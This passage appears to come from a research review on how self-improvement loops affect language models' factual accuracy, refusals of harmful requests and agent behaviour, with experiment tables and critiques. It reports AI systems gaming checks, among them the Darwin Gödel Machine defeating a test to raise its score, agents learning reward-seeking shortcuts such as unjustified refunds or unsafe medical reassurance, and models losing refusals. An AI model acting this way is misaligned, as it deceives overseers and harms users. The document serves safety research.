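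Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned some models, but only once each, on a correction dataset from earlier research, before having them revise their answers. Accuracy and calibration improved for Llama-2 and got worse for the DeepSeek model. These experiments don't show what happens when a model trains on its own answers round after round. The paper's abstract says that recalibrating a model after every round works best, but its results favour recalibrating once, after the last round.

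### When training rewards fuller answers

The best evidence from a loop that does update the weights comes from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It reproduced one round of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method on Llama-2 70B, again starting from 3,200 human-written answers, and then counted true and false claims. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the previous model's 72.9% of the time.

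To measure accuracy, the researchers used FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. They tested biographies of 183 people, 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact), and 141 prompts from a collection called FAVA. These are the results before and after the self-judged round:

| Test | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | FActScore | Change in length |
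|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 | +22% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 | +64% |
| FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 | +69% |

The new model's answers contained more true claims and more false claims on all three tests. On biographies, it added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per answer, so only about 30% of the net added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims in the original biographies. On Alpaca Fact, slightly more than half of the net added claims were true, and the score went up.

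On FAVA, the result depends on the method of averaging. FActScore gives every answer equal weight, and by that measure accuracy fell. But if we pool the claims from all the answers, the share that is true rose from 45% to 51%. So Lin and colleagues' results are good evidence that a self-judged round can make a model state more falsehoods per answer, but much weaker evidence that it makes a typical claim less reliable.

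Length alone can't explain these results, since biographies grew the least and were the only test on which both averages fell. The paper's examples suggest that accuracy depends partly on whether the model knows enough to fill the extra space. The new model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, with many errors, but the details it gave about Ji Sung, a much better-known actor, were mostly right. A judge that rewards detail does so equally whether or not the model knows the subject well.

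Lin and colleagues ran only one self-judged round, so we don't know whether the false claims would have kept increasing. Answer length can keep growing, though. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the model trained without a length penalty gave answers about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round.

### The earlier damage from human-written answers

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on human-written answers reduced factual accuracy more than the self-judged round did. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B scored 53.1 on biographies with five examples in the prompt and made 13.5 false claims per answer. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers lowered the score by 8.4 points to 44.7 and roughly doubled the number of false claims. The self-judged round lowered the score by 2.4 points.

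The researchers' explanation is that human answers contain facts the model never learned, so training on them teaches it to write in that much detail whether or not it has learned the facts. They tested this by training Llama-2 7B on biographies it had written either from memory or using retrieved documents, which made the biographies more accurate.

| Training material for Llama-2 7B | FActScore on new biographies |
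|---|---|
| None | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its biographies written with documents | 35.7 |
| DPO, with FActScore choosing between its own biographies | 41.6 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 |

The biographies written with documents scored 55.4, far above anything the model could write alone, but training the model on them made it less accurate. Training it to prefer them to its own work was even worse and led to nearly 35 false claims per biography. The best result came from the model's own text, selected by an external check. A model's own output can therefore be better training material for factual accuracy than more accurate text from elsewhere, provided that something outside the model selects it.

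Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, also found that most of the loss in truthfulness came from the supervised step. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, with 1.4 to 7 billion weights, on about 100,000 pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied reinforcement learning or DPO. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by an average of 25% according to the text, but truthfulness "slightly decreases" according to the caption of the figure showing these results.

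Both descriptions could be fair if 25% is a relative fall. For example, a model that dropped from 32% to 24% would have lost a quarter of its accuracy but only eight percentage points. A score that low would be close to guessing, since each question had four or five options. Without exact scores for each model, the 25% figure is weak evidence. The smallest model also failed to repeat any of the listed options on about 8% of questions even before training, so some of the measured inaccuracy may come from trouble with the format.

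The same training made the models better at recognising immoral actions. On average, they failed to identify wrong acts as immoral 57% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards. A model can therefore improve on one measure of alignment without becoming more truthful. But Li and colleagues used human preferences and a single pass of training, so their findings apply to the kind of model that often enters a self-improvement loop, not to the loop itself.

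### Using the model's own doubt as a reward

A model may have information about its own accuracy that an ordinary quality score ignores. If it gives the same answer nearly every time someone asks a question, that answer is more likely to be right than one that changes with each attempt. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned this into a reward:

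1. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, such as a request for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims and turns every claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. Llama-1 7B answers each question 20 times. If its most common answer appears 17 times, the claim gets a score of 0.85.
4. The average over all claims is the score of the whole answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones.

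When the confidence score is used, no person or encyclopedia checks the facts. The researchers also tested a version that used FActScore instead. They report that factuality training reduced the error rate on people and medical conditions outside the training set. For models with 7 billion weights, the error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than for Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model.

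Llama-2-chat is easy to beat on this measure. In Lin and colleagues' tests, its 70B version made 43.6 false claims per biography, more than any model they trained themselves. A stricter test is whether DPO increases a model's true claims while reducing its false ones. Only the version that checked claims against Wikipedia passed. The confidence version narrowly failed, so it is a useful but weaker substitute when no reference exists.

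Confidence is also an unreliable way to detect common misconceptions. A model that has read the same myth thousands of times may repeat it in all 20 attempts and earn the top confidence score. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to elicit such answers, whereas the biography and medical tests ask mostly about ordinary facts.

It's less clear whether this reward would keep working over repeated rounds. Tian and colleagues trained for one round, and their confidence scores came from Llama-1 7B, which didn't change during training. If each new model supplied its own confidence scores, it might raise them just by becoming more consistent in its mistakes, as happened with majority-vote training.

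A more recent method, *Do I Really Know?* (2026), trains a model to check its own answers to short factual questions. Each training example contains an answer followed by steps that verify it. If the answer is false, the model is trained only on the verification steps, because training on a false answer would make the model more likely to repeat it. This requires knowing which answers are false, so the method probably uses some outside information too.

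Lin and colleagues' own remedy uses an outside check more openly. For factual prompts, they replaced the human-written answers with ones from the original model, which avoided teaching it unfamiliar facts. They then added preference pairs in which a system with access to reference documents judged one answer more accurate. On biographies, the final model made 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 after the ordinary self-judged round. GPT-4 rated its answers as highly as before, preferring them 51.2% of the time.

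Keeping both kinds of preference pair was important. When the researchers trained the ordinary fine-tuned model only on the factual pairs, false claims fell to 23.9 per biography, but its win rate against the ordinary self-judged model was only 40.8%. So accuracy and helpfulness compete when the training signal covers only one of them, and much of that conflict disappears when it covers both. The experiment used a single round and two fixed reward signals, though, and a model trained for longer might learn to score well on both without becoming more accurate.

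### Fluency and accuracy over many rounds

None of these training studies measures both fluency and factual accuracy over many rounds of a model learning from its own selected answers. The closest evidence comes from research on model collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that an earlier study found a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" when language models train repeatedly on generated text. This supports the worry that accuracy doesn't keep pace with fluency, but a loop that filters the model's answers could behave quite differently.

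Within a single training run, a model's own reward can rise while its accuracy falls. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studied models that turn questions into database queries. The researchers measured accuracy by running the queries, and compared it with the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. Without written reasoning in the training data, accuracy peaked and then dropped while the reward kept climbing, but with reasoning, both rose and levelled off together. Because a query either returns the right records or doesn't, accuracy in this experiment is closer to the correctness of a program than to the factual accuracy of a biography.

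Fluency may not keep rising either. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) measured the coherence of a model's writing while repeated fine-tuning strengthened a chosen trait. Coherence tended to fall where the trait grew stronger. It fell less with DPO, but the model's sentences became drastically shorter. A long loop could therefore damage the writing as well as the facts, which would at least give readers a visible sign that something had gone wrong.

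## Do refusals of harmful requests survive repeated self-training?

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. A self-improvement loop that starts from such a model rarely rewards it for continuing to refuse. In mathematics training, for example, the reward depends on correct answers, and the problems include no harmful requests. Refusals might survive because the training doesn't target them, or they might weaken because every update to the weights also affects behaviour other than the skill being practised.

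### Training for capability alone

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested this on three small chat models. They trained each one for 500 steps with Absolute Zero, the method behind Zhao and colleagues' gains in coding and mathematics, and separately with EVOL-RL, a reinforcement learning method that improves mathematical reasoning without labelled answers. Neither method rewards or penalises anything to do with safety. The researchers measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. These are the results for EVOL-RL:

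| Model | Refusal rate at the start | Refusal rate after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero gave similar results. With both methods, the models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and then the decline slowed. The change is larger in relative terms, since Qwen3 went from answering about 1% of harmful requests to about 30%.

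The researchers also trained Gemma-2 2B for 5,000 steps, and its refusal rate ended at 61.2%. If that run also used EVOL-RL, which the paper doesn't specify, the rate fell 23 points in the first 500 steps and another 14 in the next 4,500, so the decline slowed a great deal but showed no sign of stopping.

Some of the figures need checking. The paper gives the same final score, 69.85%, for Qwen3 4B and the larger Gemma-2 9B. That score can't be a share of 520 requests, since 363 refusals would be 69.81% and 364 would be 70.00%. It may be an average over several runs. The overall pattern doesn't depend on any single score, because it appears in three model families and with two training methods, but it was measured on only one benchmark.

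Liu and colleagues did not compare self-training with ordinary training, so their experiment can't show whether the model's own data caused the loss. Other evidence suggests that almost any further training can cause a similar loss. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the examples whose updates conflicted least with safety training lowered the rate somewhat, but it still exceeded 50%.

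The training also damaged the model's general abilities, lowering its score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. When the researchers instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the model gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of requests after 100 examples, but to 44.8% after 5,000. Gentler updates therefore delay the loss of refusals, but a developer who runs many rounds of self-training also accumulates many updates.

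The type of update seems to matter too. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a safe rate of 63.5% after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning, and 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions from the same process. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that, under plausible assumptions, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without any loss of safety. Those assumptions can't hold for every such loop, because Absolute Zero's rewards come from running code and *Your Agent May Misevolve* still found that refusals declined.

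### Training on the model's own refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that including harmful requests in the loop as a safeguard, so that the model learns from its own refusals, can backfire badly. They ran recursive self-distillation, where each updated student becomes the next teacher, on 20 harmful requests. The starting model refused or safely answered all of them. The extra text in the teacher's prompt was a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

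When the teacher wrote the text (the off-policy variant) and the cue was "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. When the student wrote the text (on-policy), the same cue led to compliance of 47% to 57%. The cue "I like Owls" raised Qwen3's on-policy compliance to 73%. The change spread well beyond the 20 training requests, since none of them were in the benchmark.

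Meanwhile, the models did as well as before on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about length and format, so a developer who tracked only these scores would not have noticed the problem.

Several control experiments help to rule out simpler explanations:

- Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original model's prompt, without training, left compliance unchanged or lowered it. The cues don't trick the model into answering.
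- Training with the cue "Do not help with my request" caused no rise.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the starting model's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance.
- Self-distillation with "Excellent" caused no rise when the teacher stayed fixed at the starting model.
- Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no effect when they made up the whole training set.

Refusals disappeared when each round of self-training built on the last, but not when the teacher stayed fixed. The two runs used the same prompts, cue and training objective, and differed only in whether the teacher changed between rounds.

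Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones gave little protection. Off-policy training on 15 harmless and 5 harmful prompts still raised compliance to 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4, although compliance fell to 14% when Qwen3 was trained on-policy with the same mixture. Harmless prompts alone could also raise compliance, to as much as 83% for Qwen3, but only when the researchers had selected them for this effect. Training only on harmless prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a safe result, but it looks much less likely to raise compliance by accident than training that includes harmful ones.

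### A user who approves of refusals

Developers are unlikely to train a model on a fixed remark about owls, so the researchers made the experiment more realistic by replacing the remark with messages from a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B. They told this user to be positive, accept refusals and never press for an answer. In the on-policy variant, the user commented on each answer after the model wrote it. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%, even though the user at first praised refusals. In the off-policy variant, the user stated a preference before the answer, such as for clear explanations, and compliance reached 64%.

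This user had to respond positively to everything, so it also praised unsafe answers once they began to appear. That praise could have sped up the later rounds, but it can't explain the whole effect, because "I like Owls" isn't praise and worked about as well as "Excellent".

Across six sizes of Qwen3, the increase in compliance with harmful requests grew steadily with model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, became less compliant, while the 32B model's compliance rose by 64 points. Smaller models answered more harmful requests to begin with, so they had less room to get worse, but that doesn't explain why the smallest became less compliant. Abdel Sadek's group suggests that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, which gives the student a larger shift to copy. Liu's group saw no comparable trend in capability training, where models of 1B, 2B and 4B lost 24,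 23 and 29 points.

The researchers reported the most harmful checkpoint, so the 97% compliance rate describes the worst point in training, not a typical one. When training continued for long enough, the models broke down and produced nonsense. The training was not meant to teach the models anything, so there was no gain in capability to offset the loss of refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens when a developer uses self-distillation to improve coding, which would be the more important result.

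Some of the compliant answers may also give little practical help. In the run with 5 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones, Qwen3 answered 72% of SORRY-Bench requests, but its score on StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful the answers are, rose only from 11% to 18%. The two benchmarks use different questions, which may explain part of this gap.

### Why the first few words matter

Each token that a model writes depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Here are the steps" will probably continue as an answer. Safety training can therefore achieve a high refusal rate mostly by changing how replies begin. Xiangyu Qi and others called this shallow safety alignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite that work, and when they compared the self-distilled Qwen3 with the original token by token, they found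 that the KL divergence grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens of the reply.

Their hypothesis is that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of these opening tokens, and that recursion then amplifies the shift. Suppose a model begins 2% of its replies to harmful requests with an answer, and that adding the cue multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.3. After the first round, the student has those higher odds without the cue. It then becomes the teacher, and the cue multiplies its odds by 1.3 again. After $n$ rounds,

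$$\text{odds}_n=1.3^{\,n}\times\text{odds}_0.$$

| Share of replies that begin with an answer | Start | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student becomes the next teacher | 2% | 22% | 80% | 98% |
| The teacher stays fixed | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

With a fixed teacher, the student can copy only the first small shift, but shifts compound when each round's student becomes the next teacher. Padding built up in a self-judging model's answers in the same way, except that here no judge is selecting the answers.

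The example fits the control with the fixed teacher but conflicts with another control, in which "Excellent" and "I like Owls" did not make the original model more compliant and sometimes made it less so. If the cue multiplied the odds of an answer by the same constant every round, that constant would be 1 or lower, and repeated rounds would leave refusals intact or strengthen them. The cue's effect must therefore change during training. It may first replace the firm opening of a refusal with a friendlier one, which the model is then more likely to continue with an answer. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the cue itself changes compliance at every round.

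Guo and colleagues offer separate evidence that refusals are shallow. They trained a version of Llama to refuse every request in their test, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. At each layer, they measured which words the model favored for the start of its reply. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words started growing earlier and ended up stronger. So the model seemed to retain the information that a request called for a refusal, even though it answered.

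They also copied internal activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. That figure isn't very informative, because the first word depends almost entirely on the final layer's activity, so copying that activity will nearly always copy the choice of word. The smaller effect at earlier layers is more informative, since it suggests that much of the change happened late in the network.

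One possible reason refusals are more fragile than knowledge is that fine-tuning makes them more sensitive to further changes in the weights. Guo and colleagues estimated how sharply a small change would alter the probability of a refusal or of a correct answer to a science question. In one part of the final layer, fine-tuning on 100 examples multiplied this sensitivity by 11.2 for refusals and by 1.2 for science answers. The next update of the same size could therefore damage refusals more than the first did. This might make losses build up over rounds, but the researchers did not follow the measure through repeated self-training.

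In the simplest test, the researchers began the damaged models' replies with "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model with much less. Those two words can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the damaged models must still have been able to recognize them.

### Lost refusals and harmful aims

Losing refusals is different from acquiring harmful aims. A model that has lost its refusals will help someone who asks how to build a weapon, much as an unfiltered search engine would. A model with harmful aims might deceive a user or sabotage a task even when nobody has asked for anything dangerous.

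Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their result "progressive misalignment", but both of their safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they can detect only changes in how a model responds to such requests. The researchers distinguish their result from emergent misalignment, which Betley and others described in 2025 after finding that fine-tuning on insecure code led models to behave badly on many unrelated prompts. That training data contained unsafe behaviour from the start, whereas recursive self-distillation began with safe answers. The two results therefore have different causes, but this doesn't show whether the resulting models behave differently.

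The refusal experiments are easier to explain if the models lost an inhibition than if they gained a new goal. Guo and colleagues' models still had a refusal signal, and a brief apology was often enough to make them refuse again. However, those models had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody has shown the same for the models produced by recursive self-distillation.

Refusal benchmarks can detect that a model has started to answer dangerous requests, but they would miss a model that had developed harmful aims and still declined every request in the benchmark. To detect that, researchers would have to give successive models ordinary tasks in which they could cheat, deceive or cause damage, and see whether they do so more often in later rounds.

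### Anchoring the features behind refusal

If capability training erodes refusals by accident, one remedy is to hold the relevant parts of the model still. Liu and colleagues call their version circuit anchoring, and it begins by finding those parts. Within each layer, a tool called a transcoder rewrites the model's activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature gets a score for its contribution to refusing a harmful prompt $x$:

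$$\alpha=\frac{\partial\log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f}\cdot f$$

Here $f$ is how active the feature is, and the derivative is how much a small increase in $f$ would raise the log-probability of a refusal. A feature with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6. The researchers calculated average scores on three sets of harmful prompts (1,429 in all) and kept the features that stood out on every set. Between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features qualified.

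They then checked that these features affect behaviour, using the AdvBench requests, which they had not used in the search. Switching the features off in Llama-3.2 cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, and making them ten times as active raised it to 99.4%. Changing an equal number of random features moved the rate by at most about 8 points. The chosen features therefore affect refusal, but the model still refused nearly half of the requests without them, so something else must also contribute.

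During self-training, the method subtracts a penalty from the usual objective whenever these features drift from their original values:

$$\text{objective}=\text{reward for the task}-\lambda\sum_{f\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{start}}\,\|\,f_{\text{now}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Features outside $S$ remain free to change. A feature's activity is a single number, not a probability distribution, so the KL divergence needs some interpretation. One interpretation in the paper treats each activity as the centre of a bell curve with fixed width $\sigma$. The divergence then becomes $(f_{\text{now}}-f_{\text{start}})^2/2\sigma^2$, so doubling the drift quadruples the penalty.

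| Run | Refusal rate, no anchor | Refusal rate, anchored | Capability, no anchor | Capability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

On these figures, the anchor preserved nearly all refusals and reduced capability by less than half a point. The researchers compared it with a more familiar approach, which adds a reward from a separate model that penalises unsafe outputs. The reward slowed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it, and also reduced the gains in capability. The researchers present this comparison as a graph, and a reward model's performance depends on how much weight it gets, so the advantage of anchoring over a well-tuned safety reward remains uncertain.

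The anchoring results also have problems. The paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its test on Llama-3.2, a strength of 0.5 produced a refusal rate of only about 90%, so 0.1 would probably be too weak to keep refusals above 95%. The researchers say that at 0.8 the model refused fewer than 18% of ordinary harmless requests. If the true figure is near 18%, part of the model's high refusal rate on harmful requests would come from excessive caution.

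Liu and colleagues also prove that if the total penalty stays below $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusal can change by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by four therefore halves this bound. But they give no value for $C$, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many refusals might be lost. The proof also assumes that refusal depends mainly on the chosen features, which looks doubtful given Llama's 48.7% refusal rate without them.

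The anchor may have another weakness. In Guo's experiment, the signal for refusal survived, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. An anchor that preserves the refusal signal does not directly restrain the compliance signal. The anchor worked on AdvBench, but testing it on other kinds of harmful requests, including ones phrased to get around refusals, would show how broadly it protects.

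### Safety data that the model writes itself

Self-training can also make a model safer when safety is part of what it selects for. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, applied it to reasoning models, which often lose some of their safety training when they learn to reason at length. The method has three steps:

1. The model receives a harmful request with an added note saying that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. It also answers a set of harmless requests without any such note.
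2. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, discards the unsafe answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rest, with the added note removed.

The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3, before and after training.

| Size | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
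| 1.7B | 52.7% → 28.7% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
| 4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| 8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |

All four models gave far fewer harmful answers, with little change in reasoning and only a small rise in unnecessary refusals.

The added note serves the same purpose as the hints in STaR. Without it, almost none of the training data comes from requests that the model handles badly. Lee and colleagues tested a version that dropped the note, sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, compared with 77% for one that it handles safely 95% of the time. The training set therefore consisted mostly of requests that the model already handled safely. On a combined safety score where lower is better, the 8B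 model scored 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training with this version and 4.5% after training with the full method.

Why use the model's own answers when a stronger model could write better ones? Lee's group argues that they require less change. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $a$ the share of its answers that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of those accepted answers. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

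$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log a+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term comes from discarding the rejected answers and can't be avoided. It is 0.22 if the classifier accepts 80% of the model's answers. The second term is zero only if the training data has the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers. Using a teacher's answers increases it, however good they are. The note telling the model to refuse also increases it, so self-training's advantage over using a teacher isn't guaranteed for harmful requests.

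The experiments support this only in part. Training the 0.6B model on safe reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is about a thousand times larger, lowered its reasoning score from 45.0% to 39.9%. The same data raised the 8B model's score to 78.7%, slightly higher than self-written data did, but the model gave more harmful answers than before.

A more serious concern is that Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training data and decided which test answers were harmful, so the models may have learned to produce answers that this particular classifier labels safe. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) compared the 8B version of the guard with human labels on 597 conversations in which students tried to make a model misbehave, and the two agreed on only 69.5%. The guard may be more accurate on the English prompts in ThinkSafe, because most of those conversations were in Italian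 and the human labels covered whole conversations while the guard judged each reply. Still, using a different judge for the final test would have made the result more convincing.

In ThinkSafe, Lee's group also trained the 0.6B model by on-policy self-distillation, with a fixed teacher that was given the note telling it to refuse harmful requests. The combined safety score improved from 48.2% to 28.9% (lower is safer), so self-distillation is not unsafe in itself. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' harmful runs, by contrast, the teacher was given an irrelevant cue and changed after every update.

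Two other methods use reinforcement learning for safety. *Self-ReSET* (2026) starts the model partway through its own unsafe reasoning and rewards it for turning back, so that it practises correcting its own mistakes. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), including kinds that were not in training, with no loss of general ability. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models safer than supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's safe reasoning did, and preserved capability better. A model that scored 49.2% on difficult science questions scored 47.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.7% after reinforcement learning. These differences are too small to establish the capability advantage on their own.

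Together, these studies are good evidence that a model can improve its safety by learning from its own outputs, provided that a classifier, a reward or an instruction steers the training towards safety. They don't show how long the improvement would last if the training were repeated. Lee and colleagues generated their data once, from the starting model, and left repeated rounds to future work.

### Getting refusals back

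Sometimes a model returns to refusing without any training. Sorokoletova and colleagues studied 597 conversations with Minerva-7B, an Italian model. The smaller version of Llama Guard classified at least one reply as unsafe in 202 of them, and in 87 of those the model later gave a safe reply. In conversations with a recovery, the unsafe stretch lasted about two turns on average, and the safe stretch that followed lasted three or four.

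This is a weak kind of recovery. The weights never changed, and a safe reply may only mean that the user asked something milder. Students also tended to move on once an attack worked, which gave the model fewer chances to recover. With the larger version of the guard as judge, the number of conversations with a recovery dropped from 87 to 66.

Retraining on refusals works much better. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had made models less safe, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned them on 10 refusals, which brought unsafe answers down to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, though one repaired model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Exam-style benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired models also began to refuse harmless requests.

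Since the repair is so easy, a developer could add a few refusals to the training data in every round. Refusals saved from before the loop began look like a better choice than ones generated by the latest model. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of the original model's safe answers slightly strengthened refusals, while a loop that generated new answers each round destroyed them. Nobody has yet tested adding saved refusals over many rounds of capability training, where they would be mixed with much more other data.

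Repaired refusals may also be as shallow as the originals. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety to training that never properly reaches the later parts of a response, and proposes a method to complete that training. After fine-tuning had damaged three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the method reduced harmful responses to 1% or less. But attackers who supplied the opening words of the reply still succeeded 44.5% of the time, and the paper reports that other methods for preserving safety did considerably worse.

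## Does behaviour also drift when an agent changes its memory, tools or instructions?

A self-evolving agent can change its behaviour without any training, because its model's output also depends on the prompt. When a new task $x$ arrives, the agent retrieves the most relevant records of its past work, $M(x)$, and adds them to the prompt:

$$y=\pi_\theta([x;M(x)]).$$

The model's weights stay the same, but its output can change as the memory grows. Some agents also save code they have written as tools for later tasks, or rearrange the steps of their workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites its own program, and in one documented case it raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

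### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and looks for it in all four parts of an agent. When the weights were trained with Absolute Zero, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, which is consistent with the loss of refusals in other capability training.

To test memory, the researchers had SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and store strategies, then asked it for malicious code. To test workflow, they had AFlow, a search program, spend 20 iterations looking for the sequence of model calls that solved the most coding exercises. They also tried adding a reminder to the prompt in each test. The memory reminder said that memories are only for reference, and the workflow reminder said that safety matters when combining answers.

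| Response to requests for malicious code | Before | After | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With memory, about a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so harm rose less than the fall in refusals suggests. The reminders helped, but neither agent returned to its starting level.

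AFlow chose a harmless-looking workflow that makes three attempts at each problem and picks one. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals only 4.8% of the time, and a step that prefers the most detailed answer will rarely pick a refusal over code. That is close to the 5.6% refusal rate the researchers measured. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which makes 4.8% an underestimate, since some requests are much more likely than others to be refused. So an agent can lose most of its refusals even when its model is just as likely to refuse on each attempt.

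An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because that approach had worked before. Seven leading models of 2025 behaved unsafely in an average of 71.8% of the cases, and never did so without the histories. Since the researchers designed the histories to make a shortcut look attractive, the figure doesn't measure how often agents would learn one in ordinary use.

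A simulated customer service agent picked up a shortcut by itself. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety dropped sharply. Each test used only ten questions, but the logs record what changed.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents received 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and the agent could save its code as a tool. In the second task, the archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The main results don't include agents that wrote new code for the second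 task, so the models may have made the same security mistakes anyway.

The same is true of a test that used copies of eight popular GitHub projects with malicious code hidden in them. Even the best model refused to turn the code into a tool only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. An agent that collects tools will encounter malicious code more often, but its judgement was already poor before it collected any.

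### How experience tips one agent, then a group

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, propose that experience can push an agent past a point where recent rewards outweigh its training. In their single-agent test, the agent solved mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Whether or not the answer was right, the agent lost 0.7 units if it used the tool and 0.2 if it didn't. Using the tool therefore increases the expected score on a hard problem if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, and on an easy problem if it raises it by more than about 42.

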